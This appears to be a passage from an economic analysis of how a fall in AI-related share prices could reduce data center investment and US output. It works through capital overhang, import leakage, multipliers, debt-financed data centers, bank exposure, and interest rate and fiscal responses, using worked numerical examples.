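Here I is yearly investment, K is the stock of capital, δ is the share of it that wears out each year, and a measures how costly it is to change the capital stock quickly. If δ is 10 percent and a is 5, a firm with a q of 1.5 invests 20 percent of its capital stock each year. At a q of 0.8 it invests 6 percent, which is 70 percent less.

The theory is hard to apply to the companies building data centers. The decision to build another data center depends on that data center's value, but a share price reflects everything a company owns. Microsoft was worth $3.875 trillion at the end of October 2026, much of it from its software and long-standing customers. A one-third fall in its share price would not necessarily mean that its next data center is worth less than it costs.

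### Raising money by selling shares

A company that sells shares to raise $50 billion for equipment must issue 500 million new shares at $100 each, or a billion at $50. At the lower price, existing owners give up about twice as much of the company's future profits to buy the same equipment. If they think the shares are underpriced, they may prefer to postpone the purchase.

When the largest AI companies sell new shares, their existing owners still give up only a small part of the company. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from share sales in the third quarter of 2026. That was less than 0.4 percent of its market value. If its share price had been half as high, its owners would have given up about 0.7 percent of the company to raise the same amount. But a low valuation could leave a young AI developer that spends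 more than it earns unable to raise the money it needs.

### Weaker expected sales

Cloud companies order servers for the customers they expect to have in a year or two, and some of their biggest customers are AI developers. If investors stop funding a developer, it rents less computing power, and the cloud company needs fewer servers even if its own shares have not fallen. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) warns in *Financing the AI Buildout* that much of the new infrastructure depends on a small number of tenants staying creditworthy. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue that it has not yet booked, but it could collect less than that if customers are unable to pay.

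Companies with no connection to AI could also invest less. If shareholders eat out less often, a restaurant chain has less reason to open new branches, even if its own share price has not fallen.

### Capital overhang

After a boom, companies may own more equipment than they want. This excess is called capital overhang, and it can stop purchases until the surplus wears out or demand catches up. The simplest description is the stock-adjustment formula:

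I = δK + (K* − K)

K* is the stock of capital that firms want, and K is the stock they have. Gross investment, I, replaces the capital that wears out (δK) and closes the gap between K and K*.

Suppose companies own $1,000 billion of AI equipment, a fifth of it wears out or becomes outdated each year, and they want $1,200 billion. They spend $200 billion on replacements and $200 billion on expansion, or $400 billion in all. What they spend the following year, when they own $1,200 billion, depends on how much they then want:

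| Desired stock (K*) | Replacement (δK) | Change in stock (K* − K) | Gross investment (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,440 billion | $240 billion | +$240 billion | $480 billion |
| $1,200 billion | $240 billion | 0 | $240 billion |
| $1,080 billion | $240 billion | −$120 billion | $120 billion |
| $980 billion | $240 billion | −$220 billion | $20 billion |

If companies want to keep the capital they have but not add to it, investment falls by 40 percent, from $400 billion to $240 billion, even though nobody has become pessimistic. If they want 18 percent less capital than they have, investment falls by 95 percent. The formula exaggerates the speed of the fall because it assumes that firms reach the level of capital they want within a year. In practice, signed contracts and half-finished buildings would slow them down. Still, the formula shows why a modest change of opinion about AI could cause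 a very large fall in orders.

How long a surplus of servers or buildings lasts depends on how quickly they wear out. If companies have 15 percent too many servers and a fifth wear out each year, the surplus is gone in about nine months. If they have 15 percent too many buildings and only 3 percent wear out each year, it takes more than five years. Companies can install the next generation of chips in spare buildings, so chip purchases could recover while construction stayed low. Some older buildings would be unsuitable because modern AI servers need far more power and cooling than those buildings can supply.

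There was little sign of an overhang in late 2026. Google's cloud revenue had doubled in a year, and Microsoft had to lower its spending plans because other companies were late delivering data center capacity. An overhang could still appear without further building if companies lowered their demand forecasts.

### Do share prices drive investment?

Share prices and investment could fall together without one causing the other, since both depend on expected profits. EPI's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, describes expected profits as the entire reason for the construction boom. It predicts that a fall in AI shares would "almost certainly pull down much of the capex spending as well". (Capex, or capital expenditure, is business spending on lasting assets such as chips, servers and buildings.)

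Academic studies mostly support the idea that share prices and investment fall together because of a common cause. In 1990 Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny compared American companies and found that share prices did little to help explain a company's investment after accounting for growth in its sales and cash flow. Olivier Blanchard, Changyong Rhee and Lawrence Summers reached a similar conclusion in 1993 using American data going back to 1900.

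Share prices themselves seem to affect investment mainly at companies that need outside money. Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler found in 2003 that investment by the companies most dependent on issuing shares was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent ones.

The cloud companies' behavior fits this. In spring 2025 the S&P 500 fell almost 18 percent from its peak because of President Trump's tariffs, which had little to do with the prospects of AI. Figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) imply that by that autumn Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were together investing about $114 billion a quarter, nearly twice their 2024 average. Share prices had recovered by then, so this is a weak test. In 2026 chip shares had been falling since June, but the four companies' investment plans for the year hardly changed, from $720–745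 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October. However, the companies published the October plans before the worst of the sell-off.

How much a crash reduces investment depends on its cause. Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia worsened the sell-off of November 2026, but it gave Microsoft no reason to want fewer servers. If shares fell because AI services were selling badly, companies like Microsoft would have to reconsider their planned data centers.

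### Can the cloud companies pay from their own cash?

Dean Baker argued in Truthdig's *Unpuzzling the Plunge*, written during the tariff sell-off of 2025, that a falling stock market does little direct harm to investment. Companies usually pay for new equipment with past profits, bank loans and bonds, and rarely issue shares to do so. He saw the internet bubble as an exception, because many startups without profits sold shares and spent the money on computers. Most AI spending, by contrast, came from rich companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft. He wrote that if they cut back, it would be because they no longer expected large profits from AI, not because a crash had kept them from raising money.

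Furman finds that spending on data centers and their equipment has passed the level of the 1990s telecom and fiber boom. Baker thought AI spending was far smaller, relative to the economy, than internet investment in that decade, but that is no longer true.

The companies have also begun to spend more on investment than their operations bring in. Ehsan calculates from the accounts of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle that their combined capital expenditure was $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operating cash flow, the cash left from customers' payments after running costs, was $542.9 billion. Capital expenditure had never exceeded cash flow in records going back to 2011, and a year earlier the five had a surplus of $143.5 billion. They have cut share buybacks by 83 percent, but they still paid shareholders $50.6 billion in dividends and buybacks, so they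 had to find about $65 billion from savings, borrowing and share sales.

These figures weaken Baker's argument less than they seem to. If nobody had been willing to lend to the five companies or buy their new shares in late 2026, they could have stopped paying shareholders and still covered all but $14 billion, or 2.5 percent, of their capital expenditure. Meta alone also had over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

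The five companies could not fund their spending from cash flow for long if it kept growing as it has. In June, South (2026) estimated in *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* that AI capital expenditure was growing by 70 percent a year and cash flow by 23 percent. After one more year at those rates, the companies would spend about $950 billion in nine months and take in about $670 billion. Outside investors would have to supply almost 30 percent of the money. If a crash frightened those investors off, even companies that still believed in AI would have to cut spending.

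The total also combines companies in very different financial positions. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft had $18.6 billion left after its capital expenditure, while Alphabet was $9.1 billion short. Oracle was already $24 billion short by June, and would therefore have to cut back much sooner than Microsoft. The companies also rely increasingly on data centers that other firms own and finance with debt, and those firms have far less cash.

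### How much spending is at risk

According to Furman, the United States spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centers and the computers and communications equipment that fill them. This includes ordinary office computers, so not all of it is due to AI. To isolate the boom, he compares spending with its trend from 2015 to 2022. By the third quarter of 2026, the gap was 1.3 percent of GDP, or roughly $440 billion a year, and it was on course to reach 1.6 percent of GDP by the end of the year.

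The cloud companies' own accounts are a less reliable guide. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), explains that these figures include investment unrelated to AI and leave out much of the cost of data centers the companies lease. Some of the spending also takes place in other countries.

Most of the money spent on an AI campus goes on equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus drawing 200 megawatts costs about $8.2 billion. Computers and other information technology account for $5.6 billion of this, the building and its fittings for $2.2 billion, and extra power infrastructure for $0.4 billion.

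Companies plan to spend much more on data centers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) expect construction of announced data centers to intensify. *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper from 金融界, puts plans for new data centers at more than $1 trillion in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. It also reports that, in the paper's middle scenario, data center investment will reach an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027.

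A crash would presumably cut planned projects before it stopped work already under way. Long waiting lists for equipment would also slow the decline in investment. Some gas turbines for data center power now take more than five years to arrive, up from two, so if one buyer cancels, another may take its place.

Other investment has been weak. Furman finds that private investment excluding data centers, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, construction spending on factories fell by 22 percent after adjusting for costs, and spending fell by 13 percent for both offices and warehouses.

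This could mean that little else would support investment if AI spending collapsed, but the AI boom may be holding other investment back. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that data center investment is pushing interest rates up, although lower housing investment is offsetting this for now. Carollo and colleagues also suggest that expensive high-tech equipment may be squeezing other companies' budgets. If the boom ended, credit and memory chips would become cheaper, and home builders would probably respond first. Other investment would be less certain to recover, since cheaper memory chips won't lead a company to build a factory it doesn't need.

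### Why imports absorb much of the loss

Some economists have suggested that the United States would be in or near a recession without AI spending, but subtracting the investment alone overstates the loss, because without the data centers the country would also have imported much less. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that "we'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers". Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that, without investment in data centers and information technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025.

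Suppose a cloud company cancels an order for $100 million of chips from Taiwan. Investment and imports both fall by $100 million, and GDP stays the same because imports are subtracted from it. No American factory loses an order. If the company cancels a $100 million building instead, imports of materials fall by perhaps $10 million, and American builders and their suppliers lose the other $90 million.

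Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes to imports. He puts the share at close to 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment, and about 10 percent for construction. The boom has added 1.3 percent of GDP to investment, so about 1 percent of GDP goes to imported equipment and the remaining 0.3 percent, or about $110 billion a year, goes to American output.

By these percentages, construction makes up only about a sixth of the extra spending but some 60 percent of the part that stays in the country. An overhang would also last longest in construction. Electricians and building workers would therefore probably lose their jobs first, and those jobs could take years to return.

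Furman thinks that the true import share could be higher than 75 percent, but other evidence points to a lower one. According to 金融界, Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of data center spending goes on imports. Applying Furman's percentages to Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus, which has a larger share of construction, gives about 65 percent. The choice makes a considerable difference to what the United States would lose directly if all the spending above trend stopped:

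| Import share | Basis | Direct loss of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Carollo and colleagues | 0.65% of GDP, about $220 billion a year |
| 65% | Van Nieuwerburgh's campus with Furman's percentages | 0.46% of GDP, about $150 billion a year |
| 75% | Furman | 0.33% of GDP, about $110 billion a year |

These losses are similar in size to the $90–270 billion that households might cut from their spending after losing $9 trillion on shares. They don't include further effects, such as laid-off builders spending less.

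A single import share is hard to settle on because parts cross borders several times. In another Federal Reserve staff note, *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) calculate that about 90 percent of the equipment for high-technology sectors comes from abroad. Subtracting American exports of such equipment gives a net share of about 60 percent. Neither figure is exactly right for a crash. The 90 percent figure ignores the American exports that are lost when a company cancels a server assembled in Mexico with American parts, while the 60 percent figure subtracts many exports that have nothing to do with AI spending in the United States. Part of an imported server's price also goes to Nvidia in California for designing the chips, and losing that money would reduce American profits more than American jobs.

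The quarterly growth figures show the same offset. Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors. In the revised data for the third quarter of 2026, the imports subtracted about as much from GDP growth as the investment added, so by this accounting the end of the boom would hardly affect GDP.

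The Federal Reserve note by Soto and colleagues estimates a larger contribution from AI. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their estimate that AI-related investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of the economy's 2.1 percent annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. Soto and colleagues include data center buildings and power facilities, which Chinn leaves out, and they find that the net contribution changes a lot from one quarter to the next. Both calculations also count software unrelated to AI, which companies would not necessarily stop buying after a crash.

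Chinn warns that accounting alone can't show what the end of the boom would do to the economy, because the result also depends on multipliers, the knock-on effects of each dollar gained or lost. Falling imports can help an economy if buyers switch to domestic goods, but the United States makes few substitutes for the chips and servers it imports. For the same reason, lower spending on this equipment would do little further damage. Lower spending on data centers and power stations would do more, because much of the money spent on building them goes to local workers and suppliers.

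### Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico

If AI investment fell, the countries that export the equipment to the United States would lose orders. AI-related products made up 23 percent of American imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, reported in Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026). He estimates that without the AI boom, the American goods trade deficit would have been about $200 billion smaller in 2025.

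Taiwan is probably the most exposed. The United States imports more than 95 percent of its servers, and Taiwan alone supplied $86 billion of them in 2025, according to CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies. South Korea depends on memory chips. Soto and colleagues estimate that Samsung and SK Hynix together supply roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard type. China would lose less this way. Its share of American imports of data center computing equipment fell from over 40 percent to single digits in five years as buyers turned to Taiwan, Mexico and Vietnam, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*.

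Fiori and colleagues used data from 1993 to 2019 to measure how American technology booms affected GDP in other countries over the following year. They defined booms as times when better and cheaper equipment led American companies to invest more. Taiwan and South Korea gained more than their total trade with the United States would suggest. Mexico, which assembles equipment and makes components, gained about as much, while Canada gained little despite its close trade ties.

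A bust might not simply reverse these gains, because a loss of investor confidence differs from an improvement in technology. The data also end before the recent surge in AI imports, so Taiwan and South Korea are probably more exposed now than the estimates imply. If their economies shrank, they would buy fewer American goods and services, and the United States would bear some of the loss.

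## What enlarges the first loss and what offsets it

A cut in spending lowers other people's incomes, so they spend less too. If a cloud company cancels a data center, the builders who would have worked on it earn less and eat out less, and restaurants then cut their staff's hours. Debt can make the loss much larger, while government budgets and lower interest rates can reverse part or all of it.

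### The multiplier

The multiplier is the total change in output for each dollar of the first change in spending. It depends on three numbers:

- c is the share of each extra dollar of after-tax income that people spend. It is far higher than the 1 to 3 cents that people spend out of each extra dollar of wealth.
- t is the share of each extra dollar of income that the government collects in taxes or saves on benefits.
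- m is the share of each extra dollar of income that goes on imports.

Suppose spending on American output first falls by A, and output ends up lower by Y. Everything a country produces is income for someone, so income also falls by Y. People lose (1 − t)Y after tax and cut their spending by c(1 − t)Y. Imports fall by mY, and American producers don't lose that part. The total fall is then:

Y = A + c(1 − t)Y − mY

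Collecting the terms in Y gives:

Y = A × 1 / (1 − c(1 − t) + m)

If t is 0.3, m is 0.1 and c is 0.65, which is close to what Beach and colleagues estimated, the multiplier is 1 / (1 − 0.455 + 0.1), or 1.55. If companies cancel $100 billion of building work, workers and owners lose $100 billion of income before tax. They cut their spending by $45.5 billion, of which $10 billion would have gone on imports, so other American producers lose $35.5 billion. Those producers and their staff then cut their own spending, which reduces American incomes by a further $12.6 billion, and so on until the total loss reaches $155 billion.

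A includes only spending on American output. If all the data center spending above its earlier trend stopped, A would be about $110 billion after subtracting imports at Furman's estimated share. With the multiplier applied, this becomes $170 billion, or 0.5 percent of GDP.

The formula assumes that everyone cuts spending by the same share of what they lose, but an electrician with no savings who loses her job cuts back far more than a wealthy shareholder who loses the same amount of money. It also leaves out cuts in business investment, such as when a restaurant chain stops opening branches because its sales are weak. The assumption most likely to be wrong is that interest rates stay where they are.

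### The financial accelerator

In the 1990s the economists Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist described how falling asset values and tighter credit reinforce each other, a process they called the financial accelerator. Lenders can't fully observe what a borrower does with the money they lend. They worry less if the borrower has a lot of her own money in the project, because she loses first if it fails. When asset values fall, her stake shrinks and lenders become more cautious.

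Suppose a developer owns data centers worth $1 billion and owes $700 million, and lenders will lend up to 70 percent of a building's value.

1. Rents weaken and the buildings lose 15 percent of their value. They are now worth $850 million, and the developer's own stake has halved from $300 million to $150 million.
2. The buildings are now worth less as collateral, the property a lender can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. Lenders will advance only $595 million against them, so when the old loan falls due the developer must find $105 million.
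3. Credit becomes more expensive. The developer's stake has dropped from 30 to 18 percent of the buildings' value, and lenders want a higher interest rate for the extra risk.
4. The developer drops its next project and uses the money to repay debt. Builders lose the work.
5. To raise the rest, the developer sells a building. Other developers are selling too, so prices fall again, and the process returns to the second step.

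In a 1999 model that the three economists fitted to the American economy, this process made output respond about 50 percent more strongly to a change in interest rates, and investment almost twice as strongly. A rate cut that raises asset values also improves borrowers' finances, so the same process that deepens a downturn also makes rate cuts more effective against it.

The accelerator's strength depends on who has borrowed. In *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve's latest *Financial Stability Report*, 樊 (2026) notes that American household debt is below its historical median relative to GDP and that most homeowners have a lot of equity in their homes. A fall in share prices would therefore force few families to sell their homes. Business debt, however, is in the top quarter of its historical range.

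### Why losses on borrowed money do more harm

Someone who owns $100,000 of shares outright still has $70,000 after a 30 percent fall, and nobody can make her sell. If she had borrowed half the money to buy them, she would have only $20,000 of her original $50,000 left, a loss of 60 percent. Her broker would probably demand more cash or sell the shares, and such sales push prices down further.

The owner's percentage loss is the percentage fall in the asset's value multiplied by the ratio of assets to her own money. When debt funds 50 percent of the purchase, that ratio is 2. When debt funds 90 percent, it is 10, so a 10 percent fall eliminates all the money she put in.

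After that, the lender loses. A bank that keeps $10 of its own capital for every $100 of loans and loses $1 must either raise another dollar or reduce its lending by $10. A small manufacturer that has never owned an AI share may then be unable to borrow. Losses on shares owned outright don't spread this way, which helps explain why bubbles financed by debt have tended to end worse.

### What uncertainty adds

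A crash can also delay investment by making the future harder to predict, even if the average forecast doesn't change. Suppose a company can build a factory for $100 million. In a year it will learn whether the factory is worth $120 million or $100 million, which are equally likely. Building now brings an average gain of $10 million. Waiting brings the same average gain a year later, so the company builds now.

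After a crash, the two possible values are $150 million and $70 million. The average is still $110 million, so building now gains $10 million on average. But a company that waits a year can decide not to build if the news is bad. It has an even chance of gaining $50 million or nothing, so the company waits, because waiting is worth $25 million on average, less the cost of the delay.

Such projects are only postponed, and some go ahead once the outlook is clearer. But if thousands of companies wait during the same two or three quarters, the fall in orders could start a recession.

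Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that opaque AI financing can worsen sell-offs because "it is hard to know where risk resides", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Lenders that can't tell which borrowers are in trouble may refuse to lend to any of them.

### From cash flow to other people's money

Van Nieuwerburgh's paper for the Brookings Institution describes how the largest cloud companies turned to outside money as their spending outgrew their cash flow. They lease buildings from developers who borrowed to build them, or form joint ventures with investment firms. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, supply much of the debt. The borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up only to own a project and hold its debt.

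Van Nieuwerburgh estimated in a September paper that the American buildout would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year. A later version of the paper lowers the total to nearly $9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects outside investors to supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the cloud companies need for extra computing from 2025 to 2028, including about $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from securities backed by bundles of loans or leases.

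On these figures, debt pays for only about 40 percent of the total, but it is unevenly spread. The cloud companies mostly use their own money for chips and servers, while outside lenders finance buildings and power supplies. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt on those buildings and power supplies is 70 to 80 percent of their value. Construction, the part of the boom with the most debt, also employs the most Americans.

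Meta's $30 billion Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which Van Nieuwerburgh examines, is an extreme case of debt financing. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and in October 2025 their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion. Debt is therefore about 90 percent of the project's value, compared with a debt ratio of 25 percent for Meta itself at the end of 2025, using the book value of its equity.

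Meta has agreed to rent the campus under five four-year leases running from 2029 to 2049, and it can leave at the end of each one. If it leaves, the venture sells the property, and Meta must cover any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. Meta will certainly owe either more rent or the guarantee, but accounting rules let it keep both off its balance sheet for now. This advantage costs Meta over $5 billion in extra interest over the life of the venture's debt, which carries a rate of 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid on its own bonds.

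### Who would bear the losses

On a podcast about the paper, Van Nieuwerburgh said that if debt made up 90 percent of a project's value, a 10 percent fall in its cash flow could wipe out its owners, and a larger fall would hurt its lenders (许, *史上最大投资潮*). But Hyperion's income depends on Meta paying its rent, not directly on how many people use AI, and the guarantee protects lenders if Meta leaves. Most of the loss from weak demand would fall on Meta's shareholders, so Hyperion's lenders are safer than the 90 percent debt share suggests, as long as Meta can pay. The danger is that weak AI demand would trigger many such guarantees at once.

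Lenders to smaller companies have less protection. Specialist computing providers have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a vehicle to borrow another $35 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease. Chips lose value quickly, so a lender that seizes and sells them may recover little.

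Nvidia has supported some of these borrowers. In September 2025 it agreed to buy any data center capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave can't sell, in a $6.3 billion deal that runs until early 2032. The deal helps CoreWeave borrow, but Nvidia would have to pay when demand for its own chips was also weak.

| Arrangement | Who loses first if AI demand is weak | Who loses next |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company's own bonds | The company's shareholders | Bondholders |
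| A joint venture with a tenant's guarantee, such as Hyperion | The tenant's shareholders | The venture's owners, then its lenders |
| A building leased to a weak tenant | The building's owners | Private credit funds, insurers and banks |
| Loans secured on chips | The borrower's shareholders | Lenders, or the chipmaker if it has given a guarantee |

Owners of leased data centers might suffer early in a bust. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that cloud companies own some data centers and lease others, so when demand falls they may move work into their own buildings and let leases end. Lenders may also have vetted some projects poorly. He cites early evidence that lenders are making data center mortgages in order to sell them, which gives them less reason to care whether the borrower can repay.

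The financial accelerator can work through contracts as well as buildings. Chicago Booth's *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* describes how long-term commitments to buy computing raise the value of the companies that will supply it, which lets those companies borrow and build more. If investors begin to doubt that customers will honor the commitments, valuations drop and loans become harder to renew. Technology shares, private credit and data center debt all depend on demand for AI computing, so an investor who owns all three may be less diversified than she thinks.

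### What central banks say about lenders

The Federal Reserve's November 2026 report was its first with a section on data center debt. Lichtenberg reports that the report lists over $1 trillion in leases that seven large technology companies have signed but not yet started, and over $2 trillion in guarantees and contracts they must pay for whether or not they use the service. Barr expected the same companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

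European estimates are in the same range. The Bank of England estimates that the cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The European Central Bank puts off-balance-sheet commitments alone at more than $4 trillion (Lichtenberg 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

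These sums are totals of future payments, not forecasts of losses, and they ignore that a dollar due in 2045 is worth much less today. A promise to pay $10 billion a year for 20 years counts as $200 billion, but at an interest rate of 6 percent it is worth about $115 billion now. The companies also get buildings and computing in return for most of the money.

The Federal Reserve puts the largest American banks' AI-related exposure at close to $1 trillion. This covers large technology companies, data center developers, AI-related vehicles, private credit funds and electric utilities, so much of it is owed by borrowers that would survive an AI bust. Van Nieuwerburgh, counting only off-balance-sheet AI structures, estimated on a podcast that they hold about $1.4 trillion of debt, with banks having lent around half.

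A 10 percent loss on the banks' $1 trillion would be $100 billion. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements after hypothetical losses of more than $550 billion. A $100 billion loss would therefore be painful but probably manageable, even on top of other losses in a recession. According to 樊, banks' capital is near a record high, although they also have sizable paper losses on fixed-rate assets.

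Other lenders look weaker. The Federal Reserve finds that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds that lend mainly to mid-sized firms) hold much of the riskier data center debt. Life insurers' leverage is historically high, and hedge funds' leverage is the highest since the data began in 2013. Investors have been withdrawing more from business development companies than they put in, and some funds have limited withdrawals. These limits prevent a rush to sell loans, but a fund short of money lends less, including to firms unrelated to AI.

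Borrowing costs had started to react well before the autumn sell-off. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the price of insuring cloud companies' debt against default had risen, especially for companies with lower credit ratings (BIS, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*). During the sell-off, hedge funds amplified price swings by cutting their borrowing, but the Bank of England saw little damage in other markets.

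Van Nieuwerburgh considers it premature to say that AI debt threatens the whole financial system. Josh Bivens, chief economist at the Economic Policy Institute, doesn't expect an AI-driven financial crisis either. But his argument in *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy* relied on companies paying for most of their investment out of profits, which has become less true. The strength of the banks is a better reason for calm. The accelerator would probably hit data center builders and private lenders hard but leave most households' access to credit intact.

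### Interest rate cuts

When demand falls, the Federal Reserve can cut its policy rate, which makes it cheaper to borrow and raises the value of shares and homes. Economists often describe its behavior with a rule that John Taylor proposed in 1993:

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here i is the policy rate, π is inflation, and y is the percentage by which output is above or below the level the economy can sustain. With inflation at 2 percent and output at its sustainable level, the rule gives a policy rate of 4 percent. If output drops 1.5 percent below that level, the rate falls to 3.25 percent. If inflation also slows to 1.5 percent, the rate falls to 2.5 percent.

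A central bank that waits for output to fall can't offset the whole loss. Suppose a crash would reduce output by 2 percent without any rate cuts, and each percentage point of cuts raises output by 0.75 percent. Under Taylor's rule, the central bank would cut rates by about 0.7 points and output would settle 1.45 percent below normal, so the cuts would remove only about a quarter of the loss. To remove all of it, the Federal Reserve would have to anticipate the fall in output and cut rates by about 2.7 points before it happened.

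Rate cuts usually take a year or more to have their full effect. Household spending also takes up to two years to respond fully to lost stock wealth, so cuts made soon after a crash could take effect in time to support it. But companies can cancel data center orders within months, and lower rates would probably come too late to prevent the first construction layoffs.

The policy rate also can't go far below zero, because people would hold cash instead of paying a bank to keep their money. A central bank can make a 2.7-point cut if its rate starts at 4 percent, but not if it starts at 2 percent. A central bank without enough room to cut can still buy long-term bonds to push down other interest rates, although the effect is less certain. Even large cuts don't always prevent a recession. The Federal Reserve cut its rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent during 2001, and a recession happened anyway.

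High inflation can prevent interest rate cuts long before the rate reaches zero. If inflation is 3.5 percent instead of 2, Taylor's rule gives a rate 2.25 percentage points higher, while output 1.5 percent below normal lowers it by only 0.75 points. Inflation was the more pressing limit in late 2026, when some Federal Reserve policymakers had raised the possibility of a half-point increase in December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

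### Long-term interest rates and housing

Rate cuts might do little to revive data center construction. Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that AI companies were so keen to build that higher interest rates would not "deter too much of that development" (Brown 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*). If that is right, lower rates are unlikely to persuade them to build once they no longer expect the profits. Any replacement for the lost spending would have to come from other borrowers, most likely home buyers.

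Investors who sell shares in a panic often buy government bonds, which lowers long-term interest rates, and mortgage rates tend to follow. On a 30-year mortgage of $400,000, a drop from 7 to 6 percent cuts the monthly payment from $2,661 to $2,398.

An AI bust would also reduce the upward pressure that data center borrowing puts on long-term interest rates. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes how AI companies add to the long-term debt that investors have to absorb by issuing bonds and by swapping floating-rate loans for fixed-rate ones.

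Home building makes up roughly 4 percent of American GDP, so it would have to grow by about 11 percent to replace $150 billion of lost data center spending. That is a large increase, but not an unusual recovery for such a volatile industry. It would also create jobs suited to people who had lost data center work, such as electricians. Some of these workers would have to move, because cities with a housing shortage are often far from the rural sites where companies build data centers.

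However, long-term rates might not fall. The US government borrows about $2 trillion a year, and investors worried about deficits or inflation may demand high rates during a slump. The Bank of England also warns that in a more severe shock, investors with losses on shares might have to sell government bonds to repay their debts. That would push up long-term rates when home buyers needed lower ones.

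### Government budgets

Part of the government's response is automatic. When people lose income they pay less tax, and some start to receive unemployment benefits. Economists call these automatic stabilizers, and the multiplier already includes them as t. With t at 0.3, the multiplier was 1.55. If taxes and benefits didn't respond, t would be zero and the multiplier would be 2.2.

Bivens considers America's automatic stabilizers weak and notes that the 2025 budget law weakened two of them: Medicaid, which pays for poorer people's health care, and the food aid program SNAP. State governments can also deepen a downturn. Most have to balance their budgets, so those that rely on taxing capital gains may have to cut spending after a crash.

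Congress can also approve new spending or tax rebates. In the example above, $100 billion of government purchases from American producers would raise output by $155 billion. Tax rebates of $100 billion would raise it by about $100 billion, because people would save 35 cents of each dollar. Once Congress agrees, rebates can arrive within weeks, while a new bridge may take years. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that rising public debt also leaves governments less able to respond to a shock.

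### Caballero and Simsek's argument

Ricardo Caballero and Alp Simsek, in *A Risk-Centric Model of Demand Recessions and Speculation* (2020), argue that falling asset prices cause a recession through lost demand only if interest rates do not or cannot fall enough. In their model, households spend in proportion to their wealth, so at some level of asset prices they buy everything the economy can produce. The central bank's task is to keep asset prices at that level.

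A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a typical business asset earns $4 a year. Investors want the safe interest rate, r, plus a premium for risk, p, and profits don't grow. The price is then:

price = 4 / (r + p)

If r is 3 percent and p is 2 percent, the price is $80. Now investors become nervous and want a premium of 4 percent. If the central bank does nothing, the price drops to $57 and households spend less. If it cuts r to 1 percent, the price stays at $80 and spending does not fall. If it can cut r only to 2 percent, the price falls to $67. Companies then sell less and profits shrink, perhaps to $3.80, which takes the price down to $63 and reduces spending again.

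In Caballero and Simsek's model, borrowing makes the problem worse. During a boom, optimists borrow from pessimists to buy more assets. When prices fall, the optimists lose the most, leaving pessimists with a larger share of the country's wealth. Pessimists won't pay as much for risky assets, so the central bank has to cut rates further to support the same price. Caballero and Simsek conclude that regulators should limit risky borrowing in good times, even though this slows the boom.

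In this argument, a low enough interest rate can make up for the lost demand even if AI profits never arrive and AI shares never recover. The low rate can raise the value of homes and other companies, whose owners and builders then spend more. Data center companies would still fail, but total spending would hold up.

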